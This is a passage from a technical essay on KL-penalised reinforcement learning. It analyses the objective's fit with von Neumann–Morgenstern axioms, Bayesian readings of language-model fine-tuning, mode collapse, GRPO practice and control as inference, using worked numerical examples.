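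To prove the negative result, Subramani and colleagues take two trajectories with equal rewards and let F be the entropy of the action probabilities. Following either trajectory with certainty gets the same score, and mixing them gets a lower one. If the score were an expected value over trajectories, the mixture would have the same score as each trajectory. Their example penalises randomness, while a KL penalty with a uniform base policy rewards it. The mixture then scores higher instead of lower, and the same proof works with the sign reversed.

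Their definition is narrower than the KL penalties in use. F depends only on the action probabilities and not on the state, so the definition excludes base policies that behave differently in different states. F must also be finite, which excludes base policies that give some action probability zero. Neither restriction affects the conclusions. The positive proof never uses the first restriction, and the second can be avoided by ranking policies by exp(J), which gives the same order as J and equals zero where J is minus infinity. Widening the class only strengthens the negative result.

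Nor can J express every preference over policies. Suppose the diner eats lunch and then dinner at the restaurant and wants the two meals to differ, whichever dish comes first. Subramani and colleagues show, in an abstract version of this case, that no regularised objective produces this ranking. The score adds separate contributions from lunch and dinner. Preferring steak then chicken over steak twice requires chicken to contribute more than steak at dinner, but preferring chicken then steak over chicken twice requires it to contribute less. The argument still works if the base policy differs between lunch and dinner. A function that scores whole trajectories can express this ranking, so regularised RL and functions of trajectories can each express rankings that the other can't.

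J also doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations it never reaches. If the restaurant is closed on Sundays, two policies that differ only in what the diner would order on Sundays have the same J. An arbitrary function of policies could assign them different values. So "preferences over policies" is too loose a description of J, and "preferences over lotteries of trajectories", where trajectories include actions, is closer.

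Subramani and colleagues also apply the vNM axioms to environments with finitely many possible trajectories, treating each trajectory as an outcome. Any ranking in their framework is complete and transitive by definition, so a ranking that no function of trajectories can express must, by the vNM theorem, violate continuity or independence. On the menu that lists steak twice, the habit gives every order a positive probability, so J changes continuously with the probabilities. The ranking therefore satisfies continuity and violates independence.

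The axioms cover all lotteries of trajectories, including some that no policy can produce. In the surprise-dish example, no policy can make the surprise turn out to be steak every time, so J assigns no value to that lottery. The claim must therefore be that no extension of the ranking to the missing lotteries would satisfy the axioms. This is true, because an extension that did would supply the function of trajectories that the proof rules out. Subramani and colleagues don't decide whether violating the axioms counts against such objectives. They write that if preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, one may wonder how much there is to gain from the more expressive formalisms.

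### If outcomes may include anything

The repair invites a further step. If the outcome may include the order, it could also include the probability with which the diner chose that order. Give each such outcome the utility

u = r(x) − β · log( π(a) / π0(a) )

and J is simply the expectation of u. The problem with the entropy term was that the utility of steak changed with the lottery. Now "steak, ordered for certain" and "steak, ordered on a coin flip" are different outcomes and may have different utilities.

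But the same trick makes any objective an expected utility, by giving every outcome of a policy the number that the objective assigns to the policy itself. Wolitzky's diner becomes an expected utility maximiser too. The axioms then exclude no ranking of policies that numbers can represent. (Subramani and colleagues show that numbers can't represent some rankings, such as one that puts one goal absolutely first and uses a second only to break ties.) On this objection, J's violation of independence reflects how somebody chose to describe the outcomes and nothing about the agent.

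One answer is that the diner's behaviour can't determine their utility function, even when outcomes are described this way. The theorem concerns preferences over all lotteries on the set of outcomes, and most lotteries on the enlarged set are impossible. No policy gives "steak, ordered with probability one half" for certain, since a diner who orders steak half the time gets something else the other half. For example, if a diner orders steak three times in four from the two-dish menu, with an even habit, rewards of 0 and β = 1, the formula above gives −0.405 to the steak that results and 0.693 to the chicken, which averages to −0.131. Assigning the policy's total to every outcome instead gives −0.131 to both. The two utility functions give every policy the same value but rank the individual outcomes differently, so they are different preferences in the vNM sense, and J doesn't determine which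 one is right.

Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) discusses the same problem in human preferences. A man named Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to home, because staying home when he could have gone climbing would be cowardly. His preferences are circular unless staying home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying home after turning down Rome. Anyone with circular preferences could defend them by distinguishing outcomes in this way, and transitivity would then rule out nothing.

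Broome limits the defence by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defence then depends on whether cowardice is a good reason. The axioms still constrain preferences, but applying them requires a judgement about which reasons are good. *Rational Preference* (Dreier, 1996) takes a more permissive view, associated with Hume, on which it is enough that the agent does prefer one to the other. This avoids judging the agent's tastes, but the axioms then apply to preferences between outcomes that the agent may never have to choose between. We could at least ask a person about those preferences, whereas the diner's J, as just shown, doesn't determine which outcome is preferred.

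The two parts of the penalty differ under Broome's principle. The term in log π0 depends on which action the agent took. If the base policy imitates a trusted person, or marks the region where a reward model is reliable, an action's being rare under that policy may be a good reason to avoid it. An agent could care about this and still be an ordinary expected utility maximiser over order-and-meal pairs. If the main and the special differ only in how often the diner used to order them, there is probably no such reason, and they would count as one outcome under the principle.

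The log π term depends on how likely the agent was to take the action it took. It makes the same steak, ordered in the same way, worth less if the diner was more likely to order it. That could be reasonable if, for instance, a rival profits from predicting the order or settling firmly on one order takes effort. But the reason has to come from such circumstances, because neither the formula for J nor a more detailed description of the outcome provides it.

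## A language model fine-tuned with a KL penalty, read as Bayesian inference

A language model's whole reply to a question can count as one action, because nothing else intervenes while the model writes it piece by piece. If the outcome is the text that the user reads, each reply leads to its own outcome, as on the two-dish menu, and the policy and the outcome lottery are again the same list of probabilities. So J depends only on the outcome lottery and isn't linear in it.

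Korbak and colleagues interpret fine-tuning with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference, in which the base policy is a prior belief, the reward is evidence, and the tilted policy is the updated belief. This interpretation seems to avoid any conclusion about odd preferences. The vNM axioms are about preferences, so if the trained model is a belief, they may be the wrong standard for it.

### Deriving the tilted policy

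Both terms of J are averages under π, so J can be written as a single average:

J(π) = Σ π(x) · [ r(x) − β · log( π(x) / π0(x) ) ]

The reward r(x) equals β · log exp(r(x)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / ( π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) ) )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the numbers π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) don't sum to one. Let Z be their sum. Dividing each of them by Z gives a proper distribution, which is the tilted policy π*. Replacing π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) with Z · π*(x) and taking the constant out of the sum gives

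J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The term β · log Z is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only policy that maximises J, and the maximum is β · log Z.

The identity also ranks all the other policies, since a policy has a higher J exactly when it has a smaller divergence from π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that this still holds when only some policies are available. A neural network usually can't represent π* exactly, so maximising J means finding the closest policy to π* that it can represent.

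### From prior to posterior

Bayes' rule updates the probability of each hypothesis after an observation. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, and rescales the results to sum to one. The tilted policy has this form, with π0 as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the base model can give three replies. A rater approves or rejects the reply. Let the reward r be the logarithm of the probability that the rater approves, and let β be 1, so exp(r/β) is the approval probability.

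| Reply | Prior (base policy) | Probability of approval | Prior × approval | Posterior (tilted policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| "Canberra" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| "I don't know" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The fourth column sums to 0.38. This sum is Z, which here is the probability that the rater approves a reply drawn from the base model. The posterior is the distribution of the base model's replies, given that the rater approved.

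For real language models, Z is a sum over all possible texts, which nobody can compute. Statisticians with this problem often use variational inference, which searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to the posterior, measured by KL divergence. Maximising J is a search of this kind, by the identity above. When β is 1, J is a lower bound on log Z, known as the evidence lower bound. In the example, log Z is −0.968. J is −1.482 for the base policy, −1.309 for the policy that always replies "Canberra", and equal to log Z for the tilted policy.

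The penalty weight β sets the strength of the evidence. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 squares the likelihood, as if two raters had independently approved the reply, and raises the probability of "Canberra" to 89%. Lowering β to 0.1 is equivalent to ten approvals and raises the probability above 99.9%.

Korbak and colleagues' derivation requires rewards to be zero or less, because exp(r) has to be a probability. If the rewards have a maximum, subtracting it from every reward meets this condition without changing π*.

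### The case for the Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues first argue that, without the KL penalty, maximising expected reward means finding the text with the highest reward and producing it every time. If several texts tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is also optimal. They call this distribution collapse, and cite reports of less fluent and less varied text in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They distinguish collapse from faulty rewards and poor exploration, writing that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one text was the best, we would not want the model to generate only that text.

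They concede in a footnote that a user may want only the single best output in translation or summarisation, but reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor. A critic could answer that a designer who wants variety should reward it directly, such as by lowering the score of a reply that resembles earlier ones. Staying close to the base model is an indirect way to get varied replies, unless the relative probabilities the base model gives them are worth keeping.

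Another advantage of the Bayesian reading, according to Korbak and colleagues, is that it separates modelling (deciding which distribution the system should have) from inference (producing samples from that distribution). To stop a dialogue system from cursing, for example, a designer can define the target as the base model's distribution with all texts that contain curses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. The designer can then sample from this target by training a new model, or by keeping the base model and drawing replies until one contains no curses. If the system then behaves badly, the designer can ask whether the target was wrong or the approximation was poor.

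*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses this separation to approximate the tilted policy for models that outsiders can use but cannot retrain. The method runs several copies of the unchanged model in parallel, uses a small trained network to estimate how much reward each run will earn, and repeatedly drops unpromising runs and duplicates promising ones. As the number of runs grows, the results approach samples from the tilted distribution, provided the estimates are right. On three benchmarks covering online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game, the method did better than prompting alone. With enough computation, it also outperformed Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm that scores each reply against others to the same prompt. However, Hwang and colleagues say that in practice one may want only the best of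 the final runs. A system that keeps only the best run is choosing among runs, even if the runs themselves were sampled from the tilted distribution.

Korbak and colleagues also make a "double dissociation" argument, a term from neuropsychology, where two abilities count as separate if each can fail while the other survives. Reinforcement learning without divergence minimisation leads to degenerate text, while divergence minimisation works well without reinforcement learning, as in Generative Distributional Control. This method minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(π*‖π), which is an average over the target's texts rather than the model's own, so it can't be rewritten as a reward that the model earns. They attribute the success of KL-penalised training to divergence minimisation rather than reward maximisation. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*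 (2024), Korbak adds that matching a target distribution is strictly the more general method, with reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case.

The argument shows that a designer can get good text without maximising expected reward. It doesn't show that the reward is unnecessary, since Generative Distributional Control also uses a scoring function to define its target. It also can't distinguish between the two descriptions of KL-penalised training, because J and −KL(π‖π*) rank all policies in the same order. If one ranking violates independence, so does the other. Switching descriptions matters to the vNM question only if π* is a belief.

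Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view doesn't yet explain why, in one large experiment, expected reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. They also note that it offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

### Belief or choice

Beliefs are coherent if they obey the rules of probability and are updated correctly on new evidence. Neither condition involves the independence axiom. Being 71% sure of something doesn't imply a preference for lotteries. If the tilted policy is a belief, its spread over several replies represents ordinary uncertainty, and there is no preference for mixing to explain.

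Tilted policies update as beliefs should. Suppose a developer trains a model π0 on one reward, r₁, then uses the result as the base policy for training on another, r₂, with the same β. If both rounds reach their optimum, the final policy is proportional to π0 · exp((r₁ + r₂)/β). The order of the rounds doesn't matter, just as two independent pieces of evidence lead to the same posterior in either order.

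But in most training, the likelihood isn't based on an observation. The Australian example had one because the reward came from an approval probability. Designers normally exponentiate a reward model's score, which Korbak and colleagues describe as the standard approach but not the only one. A score of −3 isn't the logarithm of any event's probability until somebody specifies the event. Halving β then doubles the number of imaginary approvals although nobody has consulted another rater, as if a statistician had counted each real observation twice.

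Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, works out when the inference would be literal. He starts with a single joint distribution over contexts, actions and signals, which here could be prompts, replies and raters' verdicts. His main assumption is that the optimum of the KL-penalised objective is a true conditional probability in that distribution. The reward for a reply must then equal β times the logarithm of the factor by which the signal changes the reply's probability, plus a baseline that may differ between contexts. In the example, these logarithms are −1.34 for "Sydney", 0.86 for "Canberra" and 0.27 for "I don't know". They equal the original rewards plus 0.97, so the condition holds.

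Ortega's other assumption is that the value of a state of knowledge depends on what the agent knows, not on the order in which it learned it. This ties the reward for revising beliefs about replies in light of a verdict to the reward for revising beliefs about verdicts in light of a reply. He stresses that KL-penalised objectives don't meet these assumptions in general.

For a single prompt with bounded rewards, we can always satisfy the main assumption by inventing an event, say approval, that has probability exp((r − r_max)/β) given each reply, where r_max is the highest reward. A matching likelihood therefore always exists mathematically, and the literal reading depends on whether the event is real and has those probabilities. Ortega contrasts this reading with subjective expected utility theory, in which an agent's payoffs are independent of its beliefs. If the posterior is genuine, the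 payoffs are log-likelihood ratios, and the agent has no separate tastes. He adds that preferences over stochastic policies are then generally not linear in mixtures, unless the consequences include informational effort. Including it enlarges the set of consequences, in the same way that the previous section made any objective an expected utility.

Even a genuine posterior doesn't determine which action to take. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance weighs getting wet against carrying an umbrella, then makes the same choice on every such day. A language model that samples its replies from the posterior is like a forecaster who carries an umbrella on a random 70% of those days. In the example, the rater approves 72% of replies from the tilted policy and would approve 90% if the model always replied "Canberra".

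Whether this is a loss depends on what the samples are for. If a developer wants to simulate the text that people would have written, given that others approved of it, the posterior proportions are exactly right, and a model that always produced the most likely text would be a bad simulation. But a user who asks for the capital of Australia wants the best reply, and the posterior can at most help decide which reply that is.

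In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) reverse the sign of the reward, so that the tilted distribution favours bad outputs, and train a second model to sample from it. They then train the main model to make those samples less likely. In a small test, DistilGPT2 added two tokens to "This man is a". The method made outputs from a list of mostly swear words much rarer than standard training did, with nearly the same average reward. The second model's target is mathematically a tilted policy like any other, but Zhao and colleagues use its samples only to find failures. A deployed assistant's samples are the replies that users get, so its distribution is its behaviour, even if the designer arrived at it by inference. We can therefore ask whether that behaviour expresses coherent preferences.

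### Every policy is optimal for some reward

The formula for the tilted policy also works in reverse. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains how to recover the reward from the optimal policy. Solving for r gives

r(x) = β · log( π*(x) / π0(x) ) + β · log Z

This is the basis of direct preference optimisation, which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of replies without building a separate reward model. In a common model of such choices, the probability that a person picks one reply over another depends only on the difference between the replies' rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so β · log Z cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The difference then depends only on the two policies, and training can adjust π until its log-ratios predict the choices people made. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the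 method, presents this as a mapping between policies and reward functions that loses no generality.

The inversion works even if the policy was never trained on a reward. If a policy π and a base policy π0 both give every reply a positive probability, we can define the reward of each reply as β · log(π/π0), and π maximises J for that reward. Suppose a model replies "Sydney" 20% of the time, "Canberra" 20% and "I don't know" 60%. With β at 1, the implied reward for each of these replies depends on the probability the base policy gives it.

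| | "Sydney" | "Canberra" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's policy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Implied reward, if the base policy is 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | −1.10 | −0.41 | 1.79 |
| Implied reward, if the base policy is uniform | −0.51 | −0.51 | 0.59 |

This model's implied reward is higher for "Canberra" than for "Sydney" when measured against the original base model, but equal for both when measured against a uniform base policy. Doubling β doubles all the implied rewards. If a base model is measured against itself, the implied reward is zero for every reply.

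Every model with full support, including one with random weights, therefore acts as if it maximised J for some reward, so this can't be evidence that a model has preferences. The claim that a model acts as if it maximised J becomes informative only when somebody fixes the reward, the base policy and β beforehand and then checks the predicted behaviour. Song and Zhu did this when they predicted how a model's choice probabilities would change in training, although they still had to fit a scale factor afterwards.

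With π0 and β fixed, though, we can work out from a policy that maximises J how much more reward one reply gets than another, whereas a vNM agent that always picks "Canberra" shows only that it ranks "Canberra" highest. We can compare only replies to the same prompt, because adding a constant to every reward for one prompt leaves the policy unchanged. We therefore can't tell from a model's replies whether it would rather answer questions on geography or on cooking. Ortega finds the same limit for posteriors, which determine rewards only up to a baseline for each context.

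### Inference that ignores uncertainty

The Bayesian reading is part of a wider programme that treats reinforcement learning as inference about which actions are optimal. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object that the resulting "posterior" is generally not closely related to the agent's real uncertainty about what is optimal.

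In their example, an agent chooses repeatedly among N actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. The remaining actions each give slightly less than 1. A sensible agent that will play many rounds tries action 2 once. In that round it earns at most 3 less reward than it would from action 1, and afterwards it knows which action to repeat.

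The inference approach instead exponentiates each action's expected reward, which is 0 for action 2. With ten actions, a uniform base policy, β = 1 and rewards of 0.9 for the eight inferior actions, the tilted policy selects action 2 only 4% of the time and the inferior actions 84% of the time. Yet the agent knows that none of those eight is the best action, while the correct probability that action 2 is the best is one half.

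O'Donoghue and colleagues propose a modified method, K-learning, but acknowledge that algorithms from the inference approach do well when exploration is not the main difficulty. That exception covers much of language model fine-tuning, because the designer can compute the reward model's score for any text and has no unknown rewards to discover. Those scores may still not match what people want, but the formula treats them as known.

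The tilted policy's 0.71 for "Canberra" is the probability that an approved reply from the base model was "Canberra". It isn't the probability that "Canberra" is the best reply, since in the example "Canberra" is certainly the reply most likely to win approval.

### Collapse with the penalty in place

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that in common settings the objective itself asks for it. Their argument uses the ratio between two replies under the tilted policy, in which Z cancels:

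π*(x) / π*(y) = ( π0(x) / π0(y) ) · exp( (r(x) − r(y)) / β )

The ratio of two replies' probabilities depends exponentially on the difference in their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that value, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If two replies have equal rewards, their ratio stays what it was in the base model for any β, so a correct but unusual solution remains unusual relative to an equally rewarded common one.

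*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the policy cannot collapse because, as on the two-dish menu, the optimum gives some probability to everything the base policy allows. This rules out collapse only in the strict sense that no allowed output has zero probability. GX-Chen and colleagues are concerned with what a user would see in a reasonable number of samples, where an output with a probability of one in a billion would be very unlikely to appear.

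Replacing the penalty with the reversed divergence, KL(π0‖π), doesn't remove the problem either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that one strategy still gets almost all the probability once its reward advantage is large enough relative to β. If the base model uses the best strategy half the time, an advantage of 50β is enough to raise that strategy's probability to 99%. With the usual direction, KL(π‖π0), and two strategies, about 4.6β is enough.

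GX-Chen and colleagues address this by changing the rewards. Two replies are equally likely under the tilted policy when r + β · log π0 is the same for both. This sum is u from the two-dish menu, the part of J that works as a vNM utility. Their method raises the rewards of good but rare replies until u is the same for them as for a good and common reply. In their experiments on language models and on models that generate molecules, this increased variety without lowering quality.

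Researchers have also found a loss of variety that the shape of the target can't explain. When they train models on problems with checkable answers, the models often become more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, the many-attempt score sometimes falls below the base model's. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, the tilted policy gives every correct answer a higher probability than the base model does. A model that reached this optimum would therefore succeed more often than the base model on any training question, however many attempts it had.

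*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* attributes the loss of variety to the gap between the target, which is the tilted policy, and what a network can represent. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the base model restricted to correct answers, with their relative proportions intact. A real network can't match this target, so training ends up with an imperfect policy, and at small β it favors a more accurate policy even if that policy is less varied.

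An example in the paper has five possible outputs, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and nearly reproduces the base model's mix of correct outputs. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same output 88% of the time. J is higher for the varied policy when β is above about 0.064, and higher for the concentrated one below that.

In Korbak and colleagues' terms, GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the modelling, while *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* attributes it to the inference. Both explanations can be right, about different losses of variety. They describe J's optimum in the same way, and neither is an objection to the derivation, but they weaken the claim that a KL penalty by itself keeps a model's output varied.

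### How far current training keeps the penalty

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are now normally trained on these checkable tasks. The dominant algorithm is GRPO, which the developers of DeepSeek-R1 used. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* reports that GRPO's objective includes the KL penalty, but cites two 2025 papers that recommend dropping it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. The teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo have left the penalty out. However, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that most practical methods include a KL term or an entropy bonus. It also says that the expected reward causes the pressure towards collapse and that the KL term only opposes that pressure.

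Several methods from 2026 keep the penalty but adapt it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trains models without known answers by rewarding agreement with the majority of their own attempts. A model could exploit this by always giving the same answer. The method therefore applies the reward signal and the penalty only to the reasoning, not to the answer. To force agreement, the model would have to distort its reasoning, and the penalty for that grows with the length of the text. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the two directions of the divergence on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and gets better results with the usual direction. It suggests that the reversed direction keeps the output more random than is useful for mathematics.

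Other results help explain why some developers drop the penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical analysis, finds that variety keeps falling without a KL term. Adding the term preserves some variety but makes the model less accurate in training. The penalty is worthwhile if the base model is already capable, but it may hold back a weak one. *ARMOR* (2026) finds a similar conflict between stability and improvement. Raising β sharply reduced the trained model's divergence from the base model, but the base model's divergence from the trained model fell much more slowly. The trained model kept to the kind of text the base model writes but lost some of the base model's ways of reasoning.

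In *PrAg-PO* (2026), raising β to 0.04, which the paper calls strong regularisation, delayed the breakdown of GRPO training but left accuracy well below that of the paper's own method. Yet if a correct answer gets a reward 1 higher than a wrong one, the optimal policy at β = 0.04 multiplies the base model's odds of a correct answer by e²⁵, about 70 billion. That policy would almost always be right on any training question that the base model had a realistic chance of answering correctly. GRPO rescales its rewards, so the nominal β is only a rough guide, but the low accuracy probably comes from the training process rather than the preferences that J describes.

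At these small values of β, J is close to an expected utility whenever rewards differ. But correct answers all have the same reward, so ties are common, and the diner violated independence in a tie between two equally good dishes. With any positive β, J ranks the base model's mixture of correct answers strictly above every other policy that is always correct. Without the penalty, the objective is an ordinary expected utility over replies, and all policies that are always correct have the same value. A model trained without the penalty may still give varied answers, but the variety doesn't increase the objective's value.

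## An agent that acts step by step in a world with chance

While a language model writes a reply, nothing outside the model affects what comes next. But when an agent plays cards or books flights, events outside its control can occur between its actions. Its decision tree therefore has choice points, where the agent selects an action, and chance points, where chance determines what follows.

The Bayesian reading of the KL penalty has a problem when the world involves chance. Conditioning on success changes the probability of everything that could have led to it, including chance events as well as the agent's actions.

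### Control as inference

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard account of control as inference, which turns the choice of actions into a question about probabilities. Levine adds a yes-or-no variable to each step, recording whether the step was "optimal", and sets the probability of "yes" to exp(r), where r is the reward at that step. (As in the language-model case, positive rewards first have to be shifted down to zero or less.) We then suppose that every step was optimal and use Bayes' rule to infer what the agent did. The probability of a trajectory becomes proportional to

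p(trajectory) · exp(total reward)

Here p combines the base policy's action probabilities with the world's transition probabilities. If the world is deterministic, inferring the actions gives exactly the policy that maximises J with β = 1. If the world involves chance, the two policies can differ even when the agent makes only one choice.

Suppose an agent has a uniform base policy over two actions, and β is 1. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 3 or −2 with equal probability, so its average reward is 0.5. Full conditioning weights the safe action by e¹, or 2.72, and the risky action by the average of e³ and e⁻², or 10.11. It therefore picks the risky action with probability 10.11/12.83, or 0.79. The KL-penalised agent averages the reward before exponentiating, which gives the risky action a weight of e^0.5, or 1.65, and a probability of 0.38. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP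 Planning as Policy Inference*, distinguishes the two methods in the same way, using bets with rewards of 1 or 0.

| | Probability of the risky action | Assumed chance of heads | True expected reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.750 |
| Full conditioning | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.429 |
| KL-penalised agent | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.781 |

The policy from full conditioning has a lower J than the base policy it started from. We can see why from the third column, which gives the probability of success after we subtract 3 from every reward: 0.14 for the safe action, 1 for heads and 0.007 for tails. An observer who learns only that the run succeeded should conclude that the agent probably gambled and, if it did, almost certainly got heads. This inference about a past run is sound, but it is a poor basis for choosing actions, because choosing to gamble doesn't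 make the coin land heads.

With several steps, full conditioning values an action at its reward plus log E[exp V], where V is the value of the situation that follows and the expectation is over the world's random outcomes. Levine calls this rule "peculiar" because one very good possibility can dominate the value even when much worse ones are likely. In the example, the rule values the gamble at 2.31, more than twice the safe payment. Levine explains the optimism by describing an agent that can change the world's probabilities but is penalized for each departure from the true ones. For the gamble, raising the chance of heads to 0.99 brings the expected reward to 2.97, and subtracting the KL divergence from a fair coin, 0.65, leaves 2.31.

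The problem is well known. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls it "optimistic inference", and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it to the implicit assumption that the agent can influence how chance events turn out. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) concludes that the kinds of inference used in earlier work suit only worlds with little randomness.

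### Holding the chances fixed

Levine solves this by keeping the world's transition probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy vary. The agent then looks for the policy whose distribution over trajectories is closest to the posterior, and the objective becomes expected reward minus the KL penalty. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) also reports that inference yields this objective when only the policy can vary, whereas a looser approximation shifts the transition probabilities towards high-value states.

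The identity from the language-model case still holds, so maximising J means minimising the divergence from the posterior. The smallest possible divergence was zero for the language model, but here it is 1.08 nats, the difference between log Z (1.86) and the highest possible J (0.78). No policy can change the coin's odds, so the KL-penalised agent can only approximate the posterior. Levine admits that the remedy is "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" as a departure from straightforward inference.

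Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, bring both agents into one family by penalising changes to the policy and changes to the world's chances separately. With β kept at 1, the second weight has this effect on the gamble:

| Weight on changing the world's chances | Value of the gamble | Probability of the risky action |
|---|---|---|
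| 1 (full conditioning) | 2.31 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Infinite (chances fixed) | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| −10 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| −1 | −1.31 | 0.09 |

An agent with a negative weight is cautious because it plans as if the world were working against it, though again penalized for doing so. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, derive a similar range of attitudes and write that an agent with a positive weight treats the environment's move "as if it was his own move".

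We can also describe the fully conditioned agent without giving it false beliefs about the coin. O'Donoghue (2021), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, points out that β · log E[exp(r/β)] is the certainty equivalent of a gamble for an agent whose utility grows exponentially with reward. The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed payment that the agent values as much as the gamble. Such an agent satisfies the vNM axioms when it compares gambles, so valuing this one at 2.31 doesn't violate them. Its preferences differ from those of a designer who meant the rewards to be averaged. The Bayesian reading and the penalised objective therefore express different attitudes to risk, unless the Bayesian reading also requires the world's chances to stay fixed.

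O'Donoghue uses this optimism to make an agent explore. The K-learning algorithm adds a bonus for actions that the agent has rarely tried, and the bonus shrinks as the agent learns about them. The algorithm still takes a plain average over the possible next situations. Optimism makes sense for ignorance that the agent can remove by acting, but acting doesn't help the agent predict a fresh coin toss in each round.

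### The penalty on a whole run

A designer could charge the agent once, for the divergence between its distribution over whole trajectories and the base policy's, or at every step, for the divergence between the action probabilities there. The total comes out the same. The probability of a trajectory is a product of factors that alternate between the agent and the world:

p(trajectory) = p(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · P(s₃|s₂,a₂) · …

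Under the base policy, every π becomes π0 and every P stays as it was. In the ratio of the two products the world's factors cancel, so its logarithm is a sum of terms log(π/π0), one for each action. Averaging under π gives

KL(trajectories) = E[ Σ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π0(·|sₜ) ) ]

This is the chain rule again, applied over time instead of to a single choice. Bhole and colleagues state the result for any transition probabilities that the two policies share. Galashov and colleagues use a per-step penalty and discount later penalties and rewards at the same rate.

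The cancellation also explains why a KL-penalised agent has no reason to be optimistic about the coin. The coin is equally random under the base policy, so its randomness adds nothing to the penalty, and the agent gains nothing by assuming different odds.

### Working backwards from the last choice

Because the penalty is a sum over steps, we can find the best policy by starting at the end. The last choice has the same form as the language model's single choice, and the maximum of J there is β · log Z. One step earlier, each action brings an immediate reward and then leads, by chance, to a situation whose value we already know. The total for that action is

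Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′)

The values V(s′) already include the penalties for later choices. The earlier choice therefore has the same form as the last one, with Q in place of the reward:

V(s) = β · log Σ π0(a|s) · exp( Q(s,a)/β )

π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) · exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β )

The value at a choice point is β times the logarithm of the base policy's average of exp(Q/β), while the value at a chance point is a plain expectation. Levine derives this recursion for a uniform base policy, and *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) gives it for any base policy. As β approaches zero, the value at a choice point approaches the best action's value, as for an ordinary reward maximiser, and as β grows without limit, it approaches the base policy's average Q.

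Suppose that when the coin lands tails, the agent can choose to lose 1 instead of 2, and the base policy chooses each option half the time. The value at tails is log((e⁻¹ + e⁻²)/2), or −1.38, and the agent chooses the smaller loss with probability 0.73. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1.38), or 0.81. The agent takes the gamble with probability 0.45, up from 0.38, and the value at the start is 0.91.

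The recursion also shows when a KL penalty and an entropy bonus stop being interchangeable. In another of Tolpin's examples, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while the other gives no reward and may return the agent to the same choice. If the chance of returning is 90%, a KL-penalised agent with a uniform base policy and β = 1 takes the second action 46% of the time. An agent with an entropy bonus of the same weight takes it 78% of the time, because each return brings another bonus. The two objectives differ by a constant per step, which matters once the agent can affect the number of steps. Tolpin instead proposes drawing one deterministic policy at the start and sticking to it. This selects the second action with probability 0.27, however likely the agent is to return.

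### Why the plan survives

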